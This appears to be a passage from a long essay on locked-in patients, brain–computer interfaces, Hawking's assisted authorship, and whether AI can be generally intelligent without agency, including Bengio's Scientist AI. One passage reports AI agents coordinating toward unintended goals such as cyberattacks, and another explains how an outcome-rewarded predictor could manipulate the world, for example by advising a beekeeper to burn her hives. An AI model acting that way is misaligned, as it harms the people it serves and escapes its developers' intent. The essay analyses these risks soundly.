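Birbaumer's group then tried a different signal, changes in blood flow in the outer part of the brain, which they measured by shining near-infrared light through the skull. The patient hears statements such as "Berlin is the capital of France" and thinks yes or no, and a computer learns to tell the two responses apart. Once it is right about 70 per cent of the time, the researchers ask questions to which they don't know the answer. Birbaumer describes using this method with a woman whose family had lost contact with her in 2010, after months in which her brain waves gave results no better than chance.

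*Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported the same success with four patients. Birbaumer said the results overturned his own theory. PLOS, the publisher, reported that the patients had answered very positively when asked about their lives, and that Birbaumer hoped more people with ALS would now choose ventilation.

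Martin Spüler, a postdoctoral researcher at the same university, Tübingen, reanalysed the data and couldn't reproduce the result. He alleged misconduct in 2018. According to Discover Magazine's *The Fall of Niels Birbaumer*, a university commission found selective use of data, missing data, undisclosed data and scripts, and possible corruption of the data by incorrect analysis. In September 2019, the German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, barred Birbaumer from applying for its grants for five years and Chaudhary for three. According to DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the researchers had claimed to film all the examinations but had not, and had left out a good deal of data without making this clear. The journal published an *Expression of Concern* (2019) in October and its *Retraction* (2019) of the study in December.

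Leaving out data matters a great deal with yes-or-no answers. Suppose a computer guesses at random on 20 questions. It will get 14 or more right, which is 70 per cent, in about 6 per cent of sessions. If the researchers run ten sessions, the chance that at least one looks like communication is

$$1 - (1 - 0.058)^{10} \approx 0.45$$

so anyone who reports only the good sessions can find a conversation in noise almost half the time. This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of what happened at Tübingen, but it explains why investigators cared about the sessions that readers never saw.

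The DFG didn't rule on whether the patients had communicated. Birbaumer sued, and DFG (2022) announced a settlement in which both sides agreed that the procedure had been proper and that the sanctions would end on 1 January 2023. The court made no final finding about the misconduct. Birbaumer's 2024 article still counts the four patients as successes. Their cases aren't usable evidence for or against extinction, and neither are their reports of happiness. *Locked Out* treats the patients' answers as proof that some completely locked-in people are cognitively intact, which was reasonable in 2017 but no longer is.

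Guger, Spataro and colleagues also claimed a result in *Complete Locked-in and Locked-in Patients* (2017). They tested three completely locked-in people, partly by asking them to count vibrations on one wrist and ignore those on the other. Spüler disputed their statistics too.

### Spelling with a tone

The 2022 case involves some of the same researchers, including Birbaumer and Chaudhary, but a different kind of evidence. The patient, a German man born in 1985, was diagnosed in August 2015 and could neither speak nor walk by the end of that year. He used an eye tracker for a year, then answered his family with eye movements, and then used a speller that measured the electrical signals of his eyes, with which he last communicated in February 2019. He had consented to an implant while he could still communicate, and in March 2019 surgeons placed two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes in his brain,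 one in the area of the motor cortex that controls the hand and the other in the supplementary motor area in front of it.

For nearly three months, Chaudhary and colleagues asked him to attempt or imagine movements of his hand, tongue and feet, and found no consistent response. On day 86 they began using a computer to measure how fast a few of his neurons were firing and turn the rate into a tone, which was higher when the neurons fired faster and was updated four times a second. They asked him to move the pitch up or down. He changed it on his first attempt, matched a target tone on day 98, and began spelling on day 106. A synthetic voice read out groups of letters and then single letters, and he held the tone high for yes or low for no.

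| | |
|---|---|
| Days with sessions | 135 |
| Days when he tried to spell | 107 |
| Days with intelligible text | 44 |
| Average speed when intelligible | 1.08 characters a minute |
| Tone trials correct before spelling | 86.6 per cent |

At that speed, he needed about a quarter of an hour to ask for a beer to be given through his feeding tube. He asked for one on four of the days. He also wanted his head straight, gel on his eyes more often, socks but no shirt at night, and an album by the band Tool played loud. He asked his four-year-old son to watch Disney's *Robin Hood* with him. He told the engineers to turn on word recognition, and later asked why they couldn't leave the system on.

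The results call for caution because three of the paper's authors judged which text was intelligible, and they found none on 63 of the 107 days. The group had also been selective with its data before. But spelling is much harder to get by accident than a yes or a no. On his first three days with the speller, when the researchers asked him to copy words, he correctly spelled his own name, his wife's and his son's. The speller offered 30 choices at each step, so random selection would produce a particular five-letter word about once in 24 million attempts. A charitable reader can turn "jetwzt" into *jetzt*, the German for "now", but charitable reading alone would not produce a request for goulash soup followed by pea soup.

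The diagnosis is less certain. When Chaudhary and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from his eyes, they still found a statistical difference between yes and no, though only across tens of trials. He may therefore have kept a trace of muscle control and not have been completely locked in by a strict standard. This hardly matters for the extinction hypothesis, because no person or machine could read such slight eye movements, so his attempts to communicate still went unrewarded.

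### What would count against extinction?

*Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues, 2024), which Birbaumer co-authored, accepts that one good case would disprove the original hypothesis. The patient would have to learn to control an interface after becoming completely locked in, without having used it before. The paper argues that this man did so. He already knew the speller from when he communicated with eye movements, but controlling a tone with his neurons was new to him.

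Silvoni and colleagues propose to reformulate the hypothesis. They point out that the patient had gone only about four months without communicating, that his brain scan looked normal, that the implant gave clear signals, and that his family and the researchers had supported him. The tone gave him feedback within a quarter of a second, and the people around him answered what he spelled. Silvoni and colleagues think this chain from thought to action to consequence keeps purposeful communication going. In their new version, extinction would depend on a patient's social surroundings as well as on the length of the paralysis and the lack of reward.

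The 85 days without feedback strongly suggest that the man needed it to communicate, but his first attempt suggests that he didn't need it to think. He had to understand an unfamiliar instruction, want to follow it, and try something before the tone had rewarded him for anything. If his goal-directed thinking had been extinguished, he would have made no attempt for the feedback to reward. A simpler explanation is that he was trying all along but, without feedback, couldn't learn which of his thoughts would move the signal.

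The reformulated hypothesis is also harder to test. If a patient succeeds, a defender can say that the patient had good support or hadn't been silent for long enough. In his article, Birbaumer calls the case "the final proof" that completely locked-in people can communicate and says that the extinction of thinking doesn't occur. But a few pages later he assumes that several years without communication do cause a partial extinction, because some patients who had answered yes-or-no questions for years never progressed to choosing letters. Those yes-or-no answers are themselves doubtful, and brain disease or weak signals could equally have held the patients back.

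Newer implants that decode attempted speech haven't settled the question, because their recipients can usually still move something. Silvoni and colleagues give the example of a 2024 patient who could still use his eyes and neck.

### Following instructions without moving

More people have taken part in research on what doctors traditionally call a vegetative state. After a severe brain injury, these patients open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking but never respond to anything in a way that looks deliberate. Doctors test for awareness by asking the patient to do something, such as squeeze a hand or look up. This test misses patients who understand but can't move. Heilinger, Ortner and colleagues (2018) warn in *Performance Differences Using a Vibro-Tactile P300 BCI in LIS-Patients* that locked-in patients can receive the same diagnosis. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024) add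 in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* that complete paralysis of the eyes prevents doctors from detecting consciousness at all.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put a 23-year-old woman in a brain scanner five months after a road accident. She met the criteria for a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Her supplementary motor area became active when she was asked to imagine tennis, and areas involved in navigation became active when she was asked to imagine walking through her home. Both patterns looked like those of healthy volunteers.

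Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically, without her deciding anything. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds until they told her to rest, which a passing reaction to a word wouldn't do. The most plausible explanation is that she kept imagining tennis. If so, she was acting on an intention, although only in her head.

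In 2010 Martin Monti, Adrian Owen and colleagues tested 54 patients with disorders of consciousness and found that five could change their brain activity on request. One of them answered yes-or-no questions about his life by imagining playing tennis for one answer and walking through his house for the other.

The largest study so far is by Yelena Bodien and colleagues, who in 2024 reported on 353 adults at six centres. Of these, 241 showed no response to commands at the bedside. The researchers asked them to do mental tasks while recording their brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes or both, and 60 (25 per cent) followed the instructions. Those 60 could therefore understand a request, remember it and concentrate on it for long enough to produce a detectable signal. Bedside testing had missed these abilities, which fall well short of general intelligence.

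### What silence shows

The other 181 patients in Bodien's study didn't necessarily lack those abilities, because the brain test missed most of the patients who could follow commands at the bedside. Only 43 of those 112, or 38 per cent, passed it. Healthy people can fail such tests too: in 2011, Damian Cruse, Owen and colleagues asked 12 healthy volunteers to imagine moving a hand or their toes, and an electrode test failed to detect it in three of them. A patient may fail because they are asleep, deaf or in pain, have lost language but not thought, or find it hard to imagine playing tennis.

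A negative test result should lower a doctor's estimate that a silent patient can follow commands, though only a little. Suppose that 40 of 100 such patients can follow commands, and that the test detects 38 per cent of those who can and never gives a false alarm. It will miss about 25 of the 40. Along with the 60 who can't follow commands, that makes 85 people with a negative result, of whom 25, or 29 per cent, can. The doctor's estimate for any one of them should therefore drop from 40 per cent to 29. A negative result from a second, different kind of test would lower it further, but only if that test didn't fail for the same reasons as the first.

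The man with the implant shows how misleading a negative result can be. If Chaudhary and colleagues had given up on day 85, he would have entered the literature as another completely locked-in patient who couldn't communicate, and presumably as support for extinction. The seven patients in the 2008 analysis had scalp electrodes and never got the chance he got on day 86. Their failure to communicate is compatible with extinction, but also with their trying as hard as they could.

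Some people who seem unable to act still can, but nobody has noticed. *Locked Out* mentions Julia Tavalaro, whom the staff of a chronic care ward called "the vegetable" for more than six years, although she was fully aware. In 1973 a speech therapist noticed that she could move her eyes on purpose, and Tavalaro went on to write poetry and a memoir. During those six years, almost nothing she tried to tell the staff had any effect, but she still wanted to tell them. She could also still choose what to look at, so she never lost all control.

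Scott Routley, a Canadian, had been diagnosed as vegetative for 12 years when he imagined tennis or his house to tell Owen's team that he wasn't in pain. His parents had always believed that he answered them with his thumb and his eyes. If they were right, he too had some effect on the world. That would make his case a less exact test of extinction, but also more worrying, because doctors would have missed those answers.

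### How much can one patient prove?

If the German man's diagnosis was roughly correct, his case alone refutes the claim that complete paralysis always ends goal-directed thinking within months. Under the test of what someone would have to supply, he needed electrodes, a tone and about three weeks' practice with them, but nobody had to reteach him German or restore his food preferences. He had kept the capacity to make requests and plans while he had no means of carrying them out.

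His case doesn't show that most people would do as well, because his doctors found no shrinkage in his brain, whereas some other patients with ALS develop dementia. It also doesn't show what would happen after ten years, since he had waited for about four months and knew before the operation that people would try to reach him. A person with no prospect of being reached might well stop forming intentions about the outside world, but still be able to form them if that prospect returned.

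To learn more about long isolation, researchers would need to implant a device in someone who has been out of contact for years and give that person at least as much time with the tone. Success would be strong evidence against extinction, but failure would be hard to interpret because ALS would also have progressed during those years. Patients who receive an implant before their eyes fail should be easier to study, but if the device works, their intentions will continue to have consequences, so these patients can't show what happens when intentions no longer have any.

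## Can an AI system be generally intelligent without being an agent?

A paralysed person was an agent before she lost the means to act. An AI system starts without goals or ways of pursuing them, and its developers choose whether to add them. They could perhaps build a system that reasons as widely as a person but never pursues anything. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether general intelligence needs goals, and partly on whether those goals have to be the system's own.

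### Goals that nobody supplied

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that computer programs can't be agents and are therefore extremely unlikely to become generally intelligent. On his account, organisms are agents because they make themselves. A cell builds its own proteins and membranes, which maintain the conditions it needs to build more of them. This process, called autopoiesis, gives the cell a goal nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. A program gets its task, data and computer from someone else, so Jaeger regards even the most flexible language model as a tool of the people who made it.

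Jaeger's argument that general intelligence requires agency depends on how he defines general intelligence. He lists seven characteristics, including "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", so a program that can't set its own goals fails by definition, however well it reasons. But he also makes the testable prediction that programs can manage reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but can't acquire common sense, cope with ambiguity or find new ways of representing what they know. Language models now handle vague requests well enough to make this doubtful. Jaeger would call that mimicry, but then it's hard to see what a program could do to prove him wrong.

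Jaeger also applies a stricter standard for having one's own goals to programs than to organisms. A bacterium didn't choose to value its survival, just as a program didn't choose its task. Jaeger can reply that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, while the program's goal serves somebody else. That difference is real, but a slave who solves problems for his master is no less intelligent because the master benefits.

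AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which AI agents had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Jaeger could trace these goals to training that people designed, but people had not chosen the goals themselves.

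Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, agree with Jaeger that only organisms are fully autonomous, and that "agents" built from language models merely give an impression of agency. But they draw nearly the opposite conclusion about intelligence. They think general intelligence might come from systems that nobody designed as agents, such as distributed networks or materials that compute through their physical properties. Their examples are research directions, not working general intelligences. Still, two accounts that agree about which things are agents can disagree about whether intelligence requires agency, so a theory of organisms won't settle the question.

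### Maps and destinations

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, give a reason to expect that a system could be intelligent without being an agent. They start from the standard theory that action requires both a belief and a desire, and compare beliefs to a map and desires to a destination. Improving a map doesn't give you a destination. Likewise, they argue, a machine doesn't acquire new desires just by getting better at learning and reasoning.

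They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero, the chess program, is better at chess than any human, but its only desire, in their sense, is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

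Jebari and Lundborg argue that a machine can derive new desires only from ones it already has, and that a narrow desire can't produce a wider one. AlphaZero can derive a desire to move a pawn, but not one to make paper clips. So a specialised machine won't become a general agent just by becoming cleverer. They accept that programmers could give a machine wide-ranging desires, and that natural selection gave them to animals, but both are outside influences.

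A critic replied that the argument leaves out the most common way in which AI systems acquire goals, which is training that changes the system itself. Before training, a program has no desire to win at the video game StarCraft. Afterwards it behaves as if it does, although this behaviour didn't derive from any earlier desire. Training in a rich enough environment might produce wide-ranging goals in the same way. Jebari and Lundborg could say that the training procedure is an outside influence, like a programmer. One could equally count it as part of the machine, in which case the machine has acquired new desires by itself. The answer depends on what one counts as part of the agent, as does Hawking's score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

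The critic also objected to calling AlphaZero "superintelligent" with respect to its one desire, because a rock would be superintelligent too if its goal were to behave like a rock. But the critic agreed that intelligence and agency are different things. AlphaZero can't show that *general* intelligence is possible without agency, since it can only play board games. A system that could model nearly everything but had no goals of its own would show this.

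### Predicting agents without being one

Some people thought early language models were close to being generally intelligent without being agents, a view the pseudonymous writer janus set out in a 2022 essay, *Simulators*. A model that has learned only to predict text can continue a politician's speech, a lovers' quarrel or a proof. The politician in the text has aims, but the model has no stake in whether he wins. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which determine how people move but aren't people.

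If you give a good predictor the record of a chess game between two beginners, it should predict a beginner's mistake, even if it could find the best move in another context. In the same position, AlphaZero would play the best move because its training rewarded winning.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues gave another example in 2023, based on the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the answerer thinks of an object and sticks to it. A language model will claim to have thought of one, but if you make it repeat its final answer from the same point in the conversation, it may name a different object each time, always one that fits its earlier replies. The character in the text has made a commitment, and the model apparently hasn't. (A model that can keep private notes could commit itself by writing the object down.)

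Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also say that a model trained only on the distribution of human text isn't goal-directed, but that anyone can use it in a goal-directed way by putting a goal in the prompt and acting on the output. This is the "cybernetic agent" of the 2022 exchange, in which a person supplies the aim and the model supplies predictions. A short program could take the person's place by repeatedly asking the model what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and reporting the result to the model.

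The main difficulty for the simulator view is that the model may reason best only when it is simulating someone who reasons. A simulated calculation, unlike a simulated storm, has the same result as a real one. To predict a grandmaster's moves in positions nobody has played before, a model has to find strong moves, so something in it must compare possible moves. Even if the model as a whole doesn't want to win, its intelligence may come from whichever agent it is imitating at the time, which makes it less clear that the model is an example of intelligence without agency.

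### What a general agent has to know

A theorem helps with part of this question. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under some assumptions, an agent can't become good at many goals without learning how its environment works.

In this theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and a world model is an estimate of those probabilities. An agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. The goal comes from outside, so the agent doesn't need desires of its own.

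A goal can have several steps, and the number of steps is its depth. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible agent, must have a limit. If the limit is δ, then for every goal up to a certain depth

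$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

If the best possible robot would complete a task 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this robot has to complete it at least 72 per cent of the time.

To recover the world model, you offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes and then swings shut again. A robot will push it ten times, and its goal can be for the door to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot has to choose one of these goals at the start, by making a different first move for each. It can't change the door's chance of opening, so its choice depends only on which result is more likely.

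| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

The best choice is "more than *r*" when *r* is 6 or less and "at most *r*" when *r* is 7 or more. Someone who knows nothing about the door but sees the robot switch its choice at 7 can work out that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would narrow to about one percentage point. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole world model from the agent's choices alone.

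The limit on regret is what makes the choices informative. If δ is 0.3, the robot still has to choose correctly in every row of the table, because the worse goal never offers 70 per cent of the better one's chance. If δ is 0.5, it could choose wrongly at 6 or 7 but not at 5 or 8, so you would learn less about the door. In general, if *P* is a true probability, *P̂* is the recovered estimate and *n* is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the limit,

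$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 0.7, a depth of 101 and a δ of 0.5, the estimate is off by at most about nine percentage points. The error shrinks as the goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must have an accurate world model if it meets the limit on very long goals. But an agent that handles only goals decided by its next action might have no world model, because it only needs to know which action is best, not how often that action works.

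Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that a competent general agent has a world model, but not that anything with a world model is an agent. Researchers also use "world model" for learned simulators and systems that generate video, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). A system can predict how a glass will fall off a table without preferring that the glass stay whole.

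A world model may need only an objective and a method of planning to become an agent, though. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to work out good actions for any well-defined objective without further contact with the environment. The proof is also limited to environments that the agent can see completely (a later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses those it can see only partly), and it doesn't establish that the agent uses its world model to plan.

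### A predictor with no stake in the answer

The most developed proposal for a system that has the world model without the agency is "Scientist AI". Bengio founded a non-profit organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe agency as having three parts, each a matter of degree: the range of actions open to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes in its environment to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A photo classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preferred answer, but it acquires a kind of preference if its developers count mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs. Scientist AI, the system Bengio and colleagues propose, would be highly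 intelligent but have no goals, and its only actions would be to give answers.

Such a system would have two components. One proposes theories that explain the data in terms of causes and effects, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data. The other uses the weighted theories to estimate how probable an answer is. If two theories make different predictions about whether a bridge will hold, the system reports a probability that reflects both, and nothing in this process gives it a preference for the bridge holding. It could predict what a liar will say without lying, much as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it.

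*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of this design. The argument depends on two features of training. First, the data separate what people say from what is true. A newspaper's claim that a bridge is safe enters the data as the fact that the newspaper made the claim, so the system has to explain the claim and isn't rewarded for imitating it. Second, training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happens after it gives an answer, so the system has no incentive to choose answers for their effects on the world.

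Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's central theorem limits the chance of this to the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with a similar training error, before training makes any of them more likely. The other is the most that training could multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they haven't measured them in a working system.

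The theorem is about danger and doesn't show that the system would be generally intelligent. A separate argument about accuracy implies good predictions given enough data and computing power, but doesn't establish how much is enough in practice. The paper specifies what the process for separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for it. Bengio explained in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that LawZero plans to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models.

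### Asking for a research plan

Suppose a beekeeper asks a system like this for a plan to find out why her bees are dying. Her request is a fair test of whether intelligence and agency can be separated, because good research seems to involve constant choices.

The system might begin by treating mites and pesticide as equally probable causes. Counting the mites would leave the beekeeper 90 per cent sure of one explanation or the other, while weighing the hives would leave her only 60 per cent sure, so the system ranks the mite count first. This ranking is a calculation of which test is more informative, even though it looks like a decision. It doesn't require the system to care about the bees or even about finding the cause. Bengio and colleagues rely on this when they say that designing good experiments doesn't require an agent.

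Deciding what to compute is a harder case. There may be thousands of possible causes, too many for the system to work through. If it goes down a list in a fixed order, it is no more an agent than a calculator that multiplies before it adds. But it might instead judge which line of thought is most likely to succeed, and drop one that isn't producing results. The paralysed woman did the same when she looked for a proof, and in her case it was an action. The system's choices serve an aim, an accurate answer, but they needn't involve preferring any state of the outside world. So they may well be actions under the standard theory while falling outside the 2025 paper's definition of goal-directedness.

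Next, the system might ask the beekeeper whether anyone has sprayed the nearby fields, and she might go to look. Whatever the system's inner workings, its question would then have affected the world, as a web search or an order for laboratory supplies would. Choosing the next question in order to learn from the reply is an outward action on most definitions.

It matters why the system chooses a question. If training rewarded it whenever its forecasts of hive losses came true, it could earn that reward by advising the beekeeper to burn her hives, which would make the losses predictable. The ban on rewarding the system for the effects of its answers is meant to prevent this. The 2026 paper also permits searches and other tool use only when they make the current answer more accurate. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can inspect handles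 these actions, and a safety check withholds answers that seem too risky.

The predictor might therefore not be an agent, but combined with that code it chooses questions, takes in the replies and revises its plan. If general intelligence means carrying an investigation through, only the combination qualifies, and it acts. The predictor could qualify by itself if general intelligence means being able to answer any question well when asked. Laplane's patients are a reason to accept this weaker standard, because they started almost nothing on their own but did well on tests of intellect when prompted. But even they had to direct their own thinking until they reached an answer, so choosing what to compute remains the strongest candidate for a kind of agency that general intelligence requires.

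### Why developers build agents anyway

This debate began long before Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but doesn't drive you there. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would outcompete tools.

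Part of Gwern's argument is economic. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, which is too slow for a business like high-speed trading. Gwern also argues that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose which examples to learn from will learn faster than one that takes them as they come. It will also give better answers if it can decide how long to spend on a problem, which part of the input to examine, and when to use a calculator or look something up. Gwern treats all of these choices as actions, so anyone trying to build a better tool will be tempted to make it more of an agent.

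Gwern's argument may be right, but it shows only that agency is useful, not that general intelligence requires it. A student who can order any book she likes will probably learn faster than one with a fixed shelf, but the second student may still learn the subject. In practice, the consequences could be much the same as if agency were required, because probably nobody would build a pure predictor that needed a thousand times as much computing power to match an agent.

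Bengio and his colleagues accept part of Gwern's case, since they let the code around the predictor search and use tools. But they give up the advantage of training the predictor through its own actions. They say such training would fall outside their safety argument, because the predictor would again be learning from the effects of what it did. Nobody yet knows how much less capable the system is without this training.

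The companies with the most advanced models have chosen to build agents. They train their 2026 models to act with tools, and customers use them to search the web, write and run code, and operate other software. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio acknowledged in January that most leading laboratories were still betting on autonomous agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. That pressure explains the choice whether or not intelligence requires agency. But because these models are trained to act, their abilities can't show what a system without agency could do. A generally intelligent system that isn't an agent has been proposed, but nobody can yet point to an example.

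## When a device or a helper carries out an act, whose act is it?

Stephen Hawking and his computer worked much like the "cybernetic agent" of the 2022 exchange, because he decided what to say and the software predicted his words. A cursor moved continuously over the text on his screen, and he twitched his cheek to trigger an infrared switch on his glasses, which stopped the cursor at the character or word he wanted. His speed had fallen to about one word a minute by 2014, when Intel replaced his software, according to Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*.

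Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, had hoped to get Stephen Hawking back to five or even ten words a minute (Scientific American, *Chipmaker Races to Save Stephen Hawking’s Speech as His Condition Deteriorates*). Intel (2014) claimed that its new system doubled his typing speed, which would still have left him well short of that target. The system included a word predictor from the British company SwiftKey that learned from his writing, and Intel said he now had to type fewer than 20 per cent of his characters.

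It would be a mistake to conclude that the software wrote the other 80 per cent, because most letters in an English text are hardly a choice. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a passage, and estimated from their guesses that each letter carries about one bit of information, the amount in one toss of a fair coin. A free choice among 26 letters and a space would carry

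$$\log_2 27 \approx 4.75 \text{ bits}$$

so only about a fifth of what a writer types is news to a reader who knows English well. The match with Intel's figure is partly luck. But a good predictor can save most of the keystrokes and still leave nearly all of the choosing to the writer. Once Hawking had got as far as "black h", he lost nothing by letting the software finish.

He did lose something if he wanted an unusual word but settled for a common one because it was already on the screen. At one word a minute, that must have been tempting, and Intel's figures don't show how often he did it.

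### The people around Hawking

Hawking also depended on many people. The anthropologist Hélène Mialet spent ten years observing and interviewing him and those who worked with him for her book *Hawking Incorporated* (2012). She writes that his assistants, students and nurses all "act on a twitch of a cheek." A personal assistant handled his travel, email and dealings with the media. A graduate assistant looked after the machines, prepared images and helped him travel between countries with his equipment. His students drew diagrams, solved equations and extended his ideas, and nurses took care of his body.

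Mialet calls this collection of people and machines Hawking's "extended body". In the Berggruen Institute's *Hélène Mialet Remembers Stephen Hawking*, she recalls that during their first interview the computer broke down and assistants kept coming in, until she no longer knew where "he" was. When she summarised her work in *Wired* in 2013, many readers took it as an attack on a disabled man. She replied that he was not a fraud, and that heads of laboratories generally have students who do the calculations. This delegation was easier to see in Hawking's case because he had to delegate more than anyone else.

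Her evidence supports the comparison with other senior scientists, but it doesn't show that everything done around Hawking was his own act. If a student solved an equation, that was the student's act, even if Hawking chose the problem and understood the answer. If the synthesiser spoke a sentence that Hawking had put together word by word, he said it. The student had to work out how to reach the solution, whereas Hawking had already chosen every word the synthesiser spoke. A trip to a conference could include acts by both Hawking and a helper, as when he decided to go to Potsdam and his assistant chose the flight.

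Hawking also seems to have closely controlled what appeared under his name. *Towards a non-human ethnographic encounter?* (Cornejo, 2014), a review of Mialet's book, quotes her remark that he had a persistent "desire to intervene in the writing of himself". Reusing older text for several answers in her interview saved him hours of typing, but he had still approved that text.

### From attempted speech to a voice

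A speech implant carries out more of the act of speaking than Hawking's predictor did. The best-documented user is a man with ALS who could still move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck and face. Only people who knew his speech well could understand him. He communicated at 6.8 words a minute with their help and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse. In July 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech.

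Suppose he wants someone to turn on the air conditioning. When he tries to say so, the neurons near the electrodes fire in patterns that depend on the sounds he is attempting. Every 20 milliseconds, a computer reduces the signals to 512 numbers, two for each electrode, which measure how often nearby neurons are firing and how strong the signal is. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network uses these numbers, without any input from a microphone, to estimate how likely it is that he is attempting each of the 39 phonemes (basic speech sounds) of American English, or is silent.

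A language model then searches a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words for those that fit both the phonemes and ordinary English. These appear on the screen while he is still trying to speak. When he stops, the system reprocesses the whole utterance, and a large language model ranks the candidate sentences. This usually takes about two seconds. He can correct the result by looking at buttons on the screen, and then have it read out in a synthetic voice that resembles his own before the illness.

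| | Words wrong when copying | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* | 23.8% | 62 |
| Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024), in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* | 2.5% | 31.6 |
| Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*: speaking aloud | under 1% | 30.6 |
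| The same study: mouthing silently | 3.5% | 49.7 |

The first row describes a different person with ALS, and the others describe this man. By 2026 he had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaging 56 words a minute, and was working full time. His relatives and carers took about 20 minutes each morning to connect the equipment, and he then ran it himself for up to 19 hours.

The language model is what makes authorship less clear. For each candidate sentence, the system combines how well it fits the brain signals with how likely people are to say it:

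$$P(\text{sentence}\mid\text{signal}) \propto P(\text{signal}\mid\text{sentence}) \times P(\text{sentence})$$

Suppose the man tries to say "I need my bills". The sounds *b* and *p* use the lips in nearly the same way, so the signals favour "bills" over "pills" by only 55 to 45. If the language model expects "pills" four times as often in this sentence, the probability of "pills" is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.8}{0.45 \times 0.8 + 0.55 \times 0.2} \approx 0.77$$

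and "pills" is what appears, although his brain activity pointed slightly the other way. (The numbers are invented, but Card and colleagues did find in 2024 that the decoder mostly confused sounds that people make in similar ways.) If the signals had favoured "bills" by ten to one, he would have got his bills.

In the copying test, the man read a sentence that the decoder had no access to and tried to say it. The decoder got nearly every word right, so its output must have come from his brain activity. A language model on its own would have produced good English, but not that sentence. At home, nobody else knew what he was trying to say, so Card and colleagues had to rely on his own ratings. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3 per cent as exactly right, corrected another 12.9 per cent and let 26.1 per cent pass as mostly right.

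The system's mistakes usually produce fluent sentences. The man rated one such sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as mostly correct. Listeners can hear when a slurred word is unclear, but they can't tell which of these words he meant. According to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, the implant also sends nothing back to the brain, so he learns what the system has produced by reading or hearing it. In about a quarter of his sentences, he expressed roughly what he meant, but the system supplied at least one of the words.

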